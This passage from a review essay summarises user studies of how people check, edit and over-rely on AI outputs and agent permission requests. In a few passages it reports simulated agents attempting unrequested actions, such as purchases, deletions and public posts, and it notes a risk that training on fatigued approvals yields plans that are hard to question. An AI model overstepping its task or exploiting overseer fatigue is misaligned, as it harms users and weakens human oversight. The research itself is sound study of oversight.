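The paper's finding that people were 25% more successful is based on their own ratings of how close they came, not on independent grading. Three of the four tasks in each set were local edits, which suit the tool. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, often removed a smiley face's eyes when asked to remove the nose. A newer chatbot would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the gap may now be smaller. Participants also received exact instructions on what to change, so the study tested how well they could make a correction but not whether they would notice that one was needed.

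### When people have to find the mistake first

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Of the 301 prompts in those sessions, 36 corrected an assumption that the model had made, so they built two tools that list the model's assumptions and let the user edit them. Stepwise works through the analysis one step at a time, showing the assumptions and code for each. Phasewise first shows the assumptions about every relevant column, then a plan for the whole task, then the code. They then gave people analyses that contained mistakes and compared the two tools with a chat tool, in which people could read the code but had to send another prompt to change it. All three ran on GPT-4 Turbo.

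Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python each did six tasks, two with each tool. The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that the model would make two known mistakes in each, and confirmed that it failed every time in ten trial runs per tool. One task asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, but the data listed several Nivea sub-brands separately and the ratings needed cleaning. Participants knew their job was to find the model's mistakes. When they said they had finished, the experimenter checked the answer and offered up to two hints if it was wrong.

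Participants solved 101 of the 108 tasks within 15 minutes. They failed four with Stepwise, two with Phasewise and one with the chat tool, too few for a statistical comparison. The time they took did not differ significantly between the tools. But they felt significantly more in control with both editable tools than with the chat tool, and said it was easier to check the analysis and to step in when the model did something wrong.

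In 31 cases, participants said they had finished while a mistake remained. The experimenter gave 13 hints with the chat tool, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise. Participants received fewer hints with editable steps, but a difference this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.61).

The high success rate is weak evidence of how people would do alone, because they were given hints. Nearly everyone could repair the analysis once someone pointed out what was wrong, whichever tool they used. Noticing the mistake was harder, and being able to edit the steps did not clearly help with that.

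Participants' comments suggest why editing the steps might help some people and not others. One said that editable assumptions made them more critical, whereas they would "just go with" fixed ones. Another felt less need to validate the result when using Stepwise because they had already inspected every step. That is reasonable if the inspection was careful, but a step can look right and still contain a mistake, as the 31 early finishes show.

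Editing also had drawbacks. If a user changed an early assumption, the software regenerated everything below it, including corrections the user had already made there. One participant discovered this only after losing a correction, and others avoided going back because they feared losing theirs. Another would have preferred the software to mark the outdated parts rather than replace them. Phasewise also showed so much at once that participants felt significantly more overwhelmed than with the chat tool. Five participants sometimes preferred to steer by chat, including one who knew how a prompt would affect the answer but not how an edited assumption would.

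*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* reports a similar result with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. It tested PISTA, which pauses for corrections and shows the formula and an explanation each time. The researchers compared PISTA with the same agent without these features, which changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised what it had done. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one task with each version. Each task had five requirements, such as filling a price column with a lookup formula.

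The average success rate was 0.53 with PISTA and 0.50 with a stripped-down version, or about 42 and 40 of 80 requirements. Sessions with PISTA uncovered an average of 2.12 issues, against 1.75 with the stripped-down version (34 and 28 in total). These counts include issues that the tool flagged as well as those that people found themselves. The paper does not report the difference in issues as significant.

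PISTA made corrections shorter. Prompts averaged 13 words, compared with 28 for the stripped-down agent, a significant difference. In one session with the stripped-down agent, a participant had to explain which column to change, where the prices were and which blank cells to ignore. With PISTA, the same person only had to tell it to apply the price formula to orders 1 to 7. People also sent fewer prompts with PISTA, but it isn't clear how many fewer, because the paper gives two averages for PISTA (3.18 and 2.19), compared with 4.00 for the stripped-down agent.

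The researchers then asked participants to explain what the agent had done and why, and counted the relevant points in each answer, such as a step, a formula or the reason for a change. Participants made an average of 4.38 relevant points after using PISTA and 2.94 after using the other version, a significant difference. Some of the difference may be due to recall, because PISTA had just shown them formulas and explanations at each step. Even so, an analyst who can explain a spreadsheet is better able to defend it or fix it later.

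Participants also trusted PISTA more, and the researchers argue that its design supports calibrated trust. The results don't establish this, because trust rose although success barely changed, and about half of the requirements remained unmet with either version. One participant said trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking, while another kept checking by hand and still trusted it more. To measure calibration, the researchers would have had to record whether people trusted correct steps more than wrong ones.

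The comparison also removed all of PISTA's features at once, so it can't show which helped. Fifteen of the sixteen people used branches. The researchers had added branches because five of the eight people in their preliminary study hesitated to edit when they couldn't predict what would happen to later steps.

### Do more editing tools help?

In their user study of AMBIPOM, He and colleagues compared two versions of the tool, both of which let people edit the plan by hand. The basic version offered simple direct edits and global instructions. The full version added targeted instructions and commands for merging or splitting steps, either by hand or with a model's help. The study therefore can't show how either version would compare with no editing.

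The 13 participants all came from one industrial research laboratory and used language models at least daily. They received plans that could contain errors, repaired them and ran them to answer a question, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. Each person did four tasks with each version.

| Average result | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with an acceptable answer | 0.712 | 0.635 |
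| Completeness of the plan (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Rounds of editing and running per task | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of direct editing (out of 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |

People found direct editing less demanding with the full version, but they performed about 50% more operations and their answers and plans were slightly worse. He et al. suggest that with richer tools, users spend less effort making changes and more effort checking them. If a model splits one step into three, the user saves some typing but has to read three new steps and check that each passes the right data to the next.

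Some of the added tools may also have helped more than others. People who used the model-assisted merges and splits tended to produce better plans and answers than those who used targeted instructions. This fits the benchmark, where targeted instructions often failed to restore a plan's structure. But participants chose their own tools, so they may have used targeted instructions on harder problems.

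People combined the methods, often giving a broad instruction, then repairing a description or a connection by hand and running the plan again. Five people chose the model-assisted operations as their overall favourite, four chose targeted instructions, four chose global instructions and nobody chose manual editing. People still relied on manual editing for small changes when they knew exactly what they wanted. In the basic version, they rated manual edits as closer to their intentions than global instructions (6.4 against 5.6 out of 7), but also as more demanding. One participant compared a global instruction to rolling dice, and avoided using it on the whole plan in case the model broke parts that worked.

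In 169 of 178 written messages, users told the model what change to make, such as splitting a step or connecting two others. In the other nine, they described a problem and asked for a correction. Users had mostly worked out the repair before writing, so prompting helped them more with making the change than with diagnosing the fault.

Participants checked less thoroughly as the sessions went on. Before the study, they said they usually verified a language model's output, with an average rating of 5.3 out of 7. Early on, they recalculated numbers and opened the outputs of individual steps. In the second half, the researchers often saw them accept plausible results without checking. Sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, and He and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue and a rush to finish. About half of the participants used each version first, so fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference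 in success between the two.

He and colleagues call this a "trust-fatigue paradox", because trust appeared to rise from 3.6 to 5.5 while checking declined. However, the two ratings come from different questions. The first was whether people trusted information from language models to be accurate, and the second was whether they trusted the automatic merges and splits to make appropriate changes. Someone could rate the second higher without having become more trusting. The decline in checking is better supported, since the researchers observed it, but they don't report how many checks people made at each stage.

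A tired reviewer could lose much of the benefit of being able to edit. Over a long session, she might go from working like the good reviewer in the earlier ten-step example to working more like the poor one, even though her editing tools stay the same.

### Why felt control can go up or down

*From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt less in control when a model set up the controls for them. The paper's image editor, Atelier, turns a request such as "make the leaves pop" into controls. A language model chooses operations from a fixed list, and a second call to the model sets their starting values. The user can then adjust, remove or reuse the controls.

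In one example, the model proposes two controls, "Leaf contrast" and "Crisp detail". When the user raises leaf contrast from 100 to 128, the software changes three ordinary settings together: contrast goes from 20 to 49, whites from 8 to 41 and blacks from −12 to −44. She can also open the control and change any of these settings separately. The main slider then stops moving that setting, so it can't overwrite her correction. The settings the model chose are thus intermediate outputs that she can edit exactly.

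Twelve people with intermediate or professional experience edited one photograph using the AI-composed controls and another in the same program without them. Both versions included the usual manual controls and tools for selecting objects and generating new parts of an image. Participants had 20 minutes per photograph to restore its natural appearance, improve one region without changing the background, and then give the picture a look they chose themselves.

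Participants strongly preferred the AI-composed controls and said these helped them explore. They also refined the model's proposals substantially. But they reported feeling significantly less in control than when they set up the controls themselves, although their answers were more mixed when they compared the two versions directly. In interviews, they said they had little insight into why the model had proposed particular controls and values.

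Atelier's result seems to contradict the other studies, in which people felt more in control with DirectGPT, Stepwise, Phasewise, PISTA and Hippo, the tool for editing a model's reasoning. The results probably differ because the tools were compared with different things. Researchers compared DirectGPT, Stepwise and Phasewise with a chatbot, and PISTA with an agent that worked without stopping. Atelier's participants compared it with choosing every setting themselves. A slider that a model has set up may give users more control than a finished picture but less than a slider they chose themselves.

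People may also feel more in control when they understand what the model is doing. Atelier's users could change any value, but they couldn't always tell what the model had used it for. PISTA explained each step, and its users felt more in control, although the study can't separate the effects of the explanations and the editing. Amin and colleagues conclude that letting people adjust a model's interpretation does not make it transparent to everyone.

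People can also reasonably prefer a tool that gives them less control. Someone editing an image to find ideas may welcome a starting point she wouldn't have chosen, and can judge the result by eye. Someone correcting the dose in a medical table is less likely to want unexpected changes. A preference found in creative work is therefore weak evidence of which tool would help the researcher with her review.

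### What studies with 12 to 18 people can show

People clearly did better only with DirectGPT, where each task specified what to change. With Stepwise, Phasewise, PISTA and AMBIPOM, they had to work out what was wrong, and success changed little or fell slightly. This is probably because editing tools make it easier to correct a mistake but do little to help people notice it. The best evidence comes from the hints in the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, which showed that people could usually fix a mistake once they knew about it.

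The studies may also have been too small to detect a real improvement. In the AMBIPOM study, 13 people did four tasks with each version, so there were 52 tasks per version. The success rates of 0.712 and 0.635 correspond to 37 and 33 acceptable answers, a difference of four. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, with n tasks each, would be

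√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

This comes to about 0.09. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, or 18 percentage points either way, so the true difference could lie between a 26-point advantage for the basic version and a 10-point advantage for the full one. A similar rough calculation for PISTA gives a margin of about 25 points around its three-point advantage. These results don't show that the editing tools had no effect on success, or that AMBIPOM's richer tools made people perform worse.

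Reliably detecting a modest improvement would take many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 65% to 75%, a study would need about

n = 7.84 × [0.65 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.25] / 0.10² ≈ 325

tasks with each tool, or about 80 people doing four tasks with each. The number 7.84 comes from the 80% chance and the usual 5% threshold for significance. The calculation again treats tasks as independent, so the exact number would depend on how similar one person's results are across tasks and tools. Larger studies are feasible, and one on plan editing had 248 participants.

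Small studies can still detect large effects. DirectGPT saved an average of 61 seconds per task (95% confidence interval 49 to 71 seconds), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The higher ratings for control with Stepwise and Phasewise were also significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But those ratings measure how much control people felt they had, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues say future work should measure how much they actually had.

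These studies also have limits that more participants of the same kind would not fix. Most participants already had experience with the relevant software, and many could program. Someone who has never worked with a diagram of connected steps might find one harder to repair than a chat answer. The tools were also new to the participants, and people may rate a new tool generously or favour one they think the researcher built. With practice, they might edit faster, but they might also get used to clicking through the steps without checking them. Sessions of one to three hours can't show which would happen over several months.

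Researchers could test whether an editing tool helps people find mistakes or only fix them by marking the errors for half of the participants. If the tool improved results only for that half, it would be helping people fix mistakes they already knew about. The researcher with a wrong participant count in her table would then benefit more from a tool that drew her attention to the cell than from another way to change it.

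## How often do people accept an agent's output without checking it?

Some participants in the studies of editing tools knew to expect mistakes, but in ordinary use nobody warns people that an output contains an error. Larger experiments have measured how often people accept wrong outputs, but most tested chatbot answers or permission requests, in which an agent asks before it acts.

Approving a good output is not over-reliance, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 70 of them unsuitable, and two users each approve 930:

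| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable requests approved | 930 of 930 | 865 of 930 |
| Unsuitable requests approved | 0 of 70 | 65 of 70 |
| Overall approval rate | 93% | 93% |

To tell these users apart, researchers have to know which requests were unsuitable. They also have to count how often people reject suitable ones, because anyone can avoid over-reliance by rejecting everything.

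Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't show how often they accept its output without checking. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. A person who is short of time may accept an output she distrusts. Most experiments record only her decision, which doesn't show whether she checked. She may approve a correct table without reading it, or read a wrong one carefully and miss the error.

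Reports of harm can't be used to calculate a rate either, because nobody reports the times when an unread output turned out to be fine. They do show what can go wrong, as when lawyers mentioned by Ibrahim and colleagues submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The term comes from research on aviation and other work in which people supervise machines, and the problem is older than language models. A related problem is complacency, which means watching a system less closely because it usually works. Both could affect the researcher's review. She might accept an off-topic paper because the system included it, or never look for a missing paper because the list seems complete.

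### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, decided in advance which of the AI's answers would be wrong. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

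Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. So they noticed some of the errors, but rejected only 20% of the wrong answers, along with 7% of the right ones. With a system that was right 95% of the time, the same rates would mean rejecting about seven right answers for every wrong one.

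The 79.8% figure makes the harm look larger than it was, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The effect on accuracy is more informative:

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

When the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it and followed its advice on about 42% of questions, but their accuracy was only 14 points lower than that of people working alone, so very roughly a third of the wrong answers they adopted replaced a right one. About half of the advice was right, so people with the chatbot answered about 51% of all questions correctly, slightly more than people without it.

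People with the chatbot were also more confident than their results justified. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. Confidence was not significantly lower among chatbot users who happened to get more wrong advice.

Participants probably expected ChatGPT to be good at short puzzles, which is reasonable outside the laboratory. They may have accepted its advice so often partly because they were used to chatbots that are right far more than half the time. But the puzzles were short enough for people to check the advice themselves, and most who asked the chatbot either didn't check or missed the error.

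In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave offered one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each question whether they were right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for a group without pay or feedback, but still accepted more than half of it. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

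Unlike the answer to a puzzle, a forgotten fact can't be checked by working it out. Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that usually got these questions wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% with the AI's advice, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Offering money only raised the share of people willing to admit that they didn't know from 3% to 8%.

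The AI was usually wrong on the chosen questions, so the result can't be explained by people sensibly deferring to a reliable tool. For the same reason, the result is close to a worst case. It shows how much harm people can suffer under these conditions, but not how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

Both studies concern answers to short questions. The researcher reviewing a table has an advantage over someone trying to remember a film, because she can open the paper and look up the number of participants. But she may have hundreds of cells to check, and a wrong number may look no more suspicious than the rest.

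### Approving what an agent wants to do

A permission request can be free of factual errors and still go beyond what the user asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people would notice this. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions, including 11 that the assigned tasks required and seven that went beyond them.

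One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model had already allowed eight actions and left ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The table shows, for some of the unrequested actions, how often people approved them when the assistant asked.

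| Unrequested action | Person decides every action | Model screens first | Person sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven unrequested actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

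The people who decided every action approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the unrequested ones, or about 73% overall. They distinguished good requests from bad much better than Shaw and Nave's participants distinguished good advice from bad, perhaps because people can often see from an action's description that nobody asked for it, but can't see in the same way that an answer to a puzzle is wrong.

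The rules gave less protection than one might expect. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Overall, 60% of the group's unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. The difference from the group with a screening model was smaller and was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

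The study can't explain why people with rules approved actions at a higher rate. Their rates in the last column cover only the actions that their "ask" rules sent back to them, so the groups judged slightly different sets of actions. Tiredness from too many requests is unlikely to be the reason, because people with rules saw fewer requests on average (11) than those who decided everything (18). Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risks, but the study did not test this.

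Some of these approvals may not be over-reliance, because Yan's label depends on the assigned task rather than on what each participant wanted. A traveller might be glad that the assistant called the airport, even though she hadn't asked it to. If that action is excluded, the group that decided everything approved 32% of the unrequested actions instead of 40%.

People's earlier answers give a better indication of what they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants judged examples of what the assistant might do. In the group with rules, the assistant later asked to take 56 unrequested actions to which the same person had answered "never", and people approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but others probably didn't consider the request for long. People who decided every action spent about eight seconds on each.

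They also had little reason to take longer, because the assistant couldn't spend their money or read their messages. People might be more careful with a real bank account, but they might also be less careful in their third month with an assistant than in the first ten minutes. Participants reported high control with all three designs, so feeling in control was again a poor guide to the result.

Companies have much more data on real use, but the data usually don't show which requests were unsuitable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an approval rate of 93% for permission prompts in Claude Code. Either user in the table of 1,000 requests could have that rate. A coding agent asks permission for many routine commands, so most of the approvals were probably right. The rate also leaves out actions for which the user has switched off the prompts, and people are least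 likely to review those actions.

### What people say they check

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Reading permission requests carefully | 48% |
| Skimming them | 34% |
| Approving by default | 21% |
| Becoming less careful about requests over time | 34% |
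| Reviewing the agent's changes by hand | 74% |
| Checking its reasoning, logs or record of actions | 67% |
| Sometimes reducing or skipping their review of its reasoning | 42% |
| Letting the agent run with little monitoring | 40% |
| Reviewing changes step by step | 31% |

The last five rows come closest to measuring whether people check intermediate outputs. They suggest that many people check some of these outputs but fewer follow every step. A person may also review an agent's changes only at the end, after later steps have used them.

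People may overstate how carefully they work. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain it, described partial or no understanding. The two groups answered in different ways, so overconfidence may not explain the whole gap. But in the AMBIPOM study, people's behaviour also contradicted what they said about checking.

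The survey also can't show how many errors got through, because Salerno and colleagues did not observe the respondents' work. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online forums, and they may have stronger views about permissions than most users. The shares could be quite different for general users, who can't read code or logs.

Some partial checks look reasonable but leave obvious gaps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Similarly, the researcher might read the screening criteria and assume that the system had applied them correctly to all 40 papers.

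The evidence about intermediate outputs is therefore weaker than the evidence about answers and permissions. In the most direct result so far, participants in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study sometimes stopped before finding every mistake, even though they were looking for mistakes. In an experiment like Shaw and Nave's, people could review a table with deliberately planted wrong cells, believing it was an ordinary review. Without such an experiment, it isn't safe to assume that the researcher would miss 80% of her table's errors, or 40%.

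### When is it sensible not to check?

Checking takes time, so accepting some outputs unread can be a reasonable choice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models in which reliance depends on how likely people think the system is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. In a simple version, checking an output is worthwhile if

e × d × L > c

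Here e is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the person would find and fix the error, L is the harm from leaving the error in, and c is the effort of checking.

Suppose the researcher needs three minutes to check a cell, 5% of cells are wrong, and she would find and fix 70% of the errors. Checking is worthwhile if fixing an error is worth more than 3 / (0.05 × 0.7), or about 86 minutes, of her time. If only 1% of cells are wrong, fixing an error would have to be worth more than seven hours. A wrong dose in a medical review easily justifies the check, but a misspelled author's name may not.

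Someone who follows this rule with low-stakes outputs will check none of them, so a study would report that she accepted 100% of the wrong ones, although her decision was sensible. To show automation bias, a study would need evidence that people accept more errors than is justified by the effort of checking and the harm it prevents. This is much harder to show than a high acceptance rate.

The calculation uses the true chance of an error, but people have to estimate it. A long run of correct outputs lowers their estimate, sometimes too far. Suppose the researcher stops checking after 20 correct cells. If 5% of cells are wrong and the errors are independent, she had a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding no errors in those 20. The first 20 papers may also be easier than the rest. A system that reads clear reports of drug trials correctly may fail on a paper that gives different participant counts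 in the abstract and the methods.

Practitioners describe the same process. About a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they oversaw an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept making similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring". This is reasonable if later requests really are similar, but the user may miss one that only looks similar.

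Fluent text can also make errors seem less likely than they are. A person who doesn't know an answer may hesitate or write vaguely, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models can state invented content as confidently as facts. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The citations beside each cell in the researcher's table make checking easier, but they might reassure her even if she never opens one.

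### Fatigue, deadlines and other people's losses

Checking also gets harder as people tire. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, who reads and manually approves each request, called this "exhausting". Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Deadlines also make checking harder. One interviewee with three hours to deliver would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

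Time pressure does not always make people follow bad advice more often. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per question followed wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those without a limit. But rejecting the advice helped people under time pressure less. In an analysis that combined the experiments, they rejected wrong advice and answered correctly in 6% of cases, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 14%. Similarly, the researcher could suspect a number but replace it with another wrong one because she doesn't have time to read the paper properly.

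People should check more when checking benefits them more, and the experiment with pay and feedback fits this prediction. But every participant who got paid also got feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that money was the reason. Payment raises L, while feedback raises e, because a person who is told "incorrect" after following the chatbot learns that it makes mistakes.

People also check less when they can easily undo a mistake. In the survey, 82% of respondents were more likely to grant permission if the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and one interviewee relied on backups to make deletions recoverable. Spending less time on each request is reasonable in such an environment, but only if the effects stay inside it.

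Sometimes the person who checks doesn't bear the loss. The researcher saves three minutes by skipping a cell, while a wrong dose harms patients and the doctors who trust her review. If she follows the rule, she may then skip a check that would be worthwhile once the harm to others is counted. An organisation can make this worse if it rewards her for the number of reviews she completes and nobody looks at their accuracy.

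Developers should be cautious about treating past approvals as a record of what users want. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. If an agent learns from 50 hurried approvals that it may delete files without asking, it will keep doing so when the user is no longer in a hurry.

### Do agents erode the skills that checking needs?

Tiredness passes after a break, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that there is also a lasting problem, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the task. The operator then has to step in mainly in rare and difficult cases, and is poorly prepared for them.

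Agents may create the same situation. If the system extracts all the data, the researcher reads fewer papers herself, and after a year she may be slower to notice that a trial counted only the participants who finished. A student who has never extracted data by hand may not know to check for this. Either may leave such an error in the table, even though both can change any cell.

In the earlier ten-step example, the good reviewer with occasional slips repaired 70% of the wrong steps. Her review helps only if she repairs more than 38% of them, so at 35% it would make the work worse.

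Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could arise if developers use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a plan that is short, confident and easy to skim, so training on her approvals could produce more such plans, which are harder to question. They present this as a risk, not as an effect measured in deployed agents. It depends on developers not independently checking whether the approved work was right.

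The evidence for lasting damage is varied and often indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call this initial evidence, and it doesn't show that the same people became worse at finding errors. They also cite developers who say that supervising agents is dull or leaves them distant from the code. Those accounts are good evidence of boredom, but they don't show that the developers have lost skills.

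Studies of doctors come closer to the claim. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera. It reports that repeated reliance on AI recommendations can make doctors worse at diagnosis without the AI. Doctors need that skill to notice the AI's mistakes. But the research involves advice on images, and supervising an agent through a plan, a search and a table may affect people differently.

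Each experiment on acceptance took place in a single session, so these experiments don't show a loss of skill. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice within minutes of starting, so people can over-rely on AI without any decline in their abilities. Participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong advice, but this doesn't show that using AI had made them less able to reason. To test whether supervising agents erodes skill, researchers would have to give people outputs with planted errors before and after several months of supervision, and compare their results with those of people who kept doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how these effects develop in different settings.

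They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did when they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. Yan's participants already rejected most of the unrequested actions when they had to decide on every one. This may have been easier because each request described a single action in plain language, unlike a long reasoning trace.

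Mitchell and colleagues answer another objection, that better-aligned models will make close supervision unnecessary. They argue that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current laws and safety policies still require human oversight. Even if models make fewer errors, the remaining ones may be harder to find, and overseers who rarely see errors get little practice at catching them.

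Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to interpret outputs, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under an amendment, the requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

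## Does being able to edit prevent over-reliance, and what else helps?

Being able to edit an AI system's work could make people check it more carefully or less carefully. Someone who can change a plan has a reason to read it closely, and should then get better at telling good plans from bad ones. But being able to edit could also make her feel in charge. She might then assume that she would have corrected anything serious, and accept the rest.

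Both explanations predict that people will feel in control, so that feeling can't show which is right. A better test is whether people who can edit still trust wrong outputs. The evidence so far is mixed. One user who could edit assumptions reported becoming more critical, but people trusted PISTA more even though their success barely changed.

### A test with 248 people

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people from the crowdsourcing site Prolific supervised an agent in a simulation. Each person worked through six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, first wrote a plan as a numbered list, then turned each main step into a single action, such as creating an alarm.

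The study varied people's control over the plan and over its execution, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. Some people had to use the plan as written, while others could rewrite, add, delete or split its steps. The agent either carried out the plan automatically or stopped at every action. At each stop, the person could approve the action, give written feedback, or edit directly by choosing a different action and filling in its details by hand. People made direct edits 445 times and gave written feedback 254 times.

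Three of the six initial plans were flawed. The currency plan, for example, put two transactions into one step. The agent performs only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it would leave out one of the transactions. The flawed plans were all for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of higher stakes.

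The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 means the plan covers the whole request with every necessary detail, and recorded whether the final result was correct. The last four columns of the table give the share of correct results in each group.

| Task | Plan at start | Plan after editing | All automatic | Person edits plan | Person checks actions | Person does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
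| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

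Editing improved only one of the flawed plans, the one for currency. Even with that plan, about nine in ten people who could have split the faulty step still got a wrong result. The repair plan got slightly worse. Averaged over the three tasks with flawed plans, 41% of results were correct when everything was automatic, 37% when people only edited the plan, 38% when they only checked actions and 47% when they did both.

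Editing made all three correct plans worse. The average share of correct results on these tasks fell from 66% with full automation to 57% when people edited the plan and the agent then ran it unchecked. The drop was clearest for the alarm task. A perfect plan has no errors to fix, so editing it can at best do no harm, and reviewers can't meet the break-even condition.

Checking the agent's actions helped most with the trip task. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who noticed could override it. The share of correct trips rose from 6% to 23%. Checking actions alone was not enough for the currency task, because by the time a person noticed that a transaction was missing, they could no longer add a step to the plan.

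Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly changed the share of correct results. The study was large enough to detect moderate effects but could have missed small ones.

### Could people tell good plans from bad ones?

After the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. After the agent had carried it out, they said whether they trusted the process to have done so. He, Demartini and Gadiraju turned each answer into a score for calibrated trust:

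- 1 if the person trusted something correct or distrusted something wrong
- 0 if the person trusted something wrong or distrusted something correct

A plan counted as correct if it had a quality rating of 5. The average score was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group, which is no better than blind trust. Half of the six original plans were correct, so a person who trusted all of them would also score 0.50.

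In the two groups that couldn't edit, the scores imply that people trusted 87% of plans, whether flawed or correct. The flawed plans were tidy and covered most of the request, so they probably looked right at a glance. Letting people edit did not improve their judgement on any task, and made it significantly worse on the alarm task.

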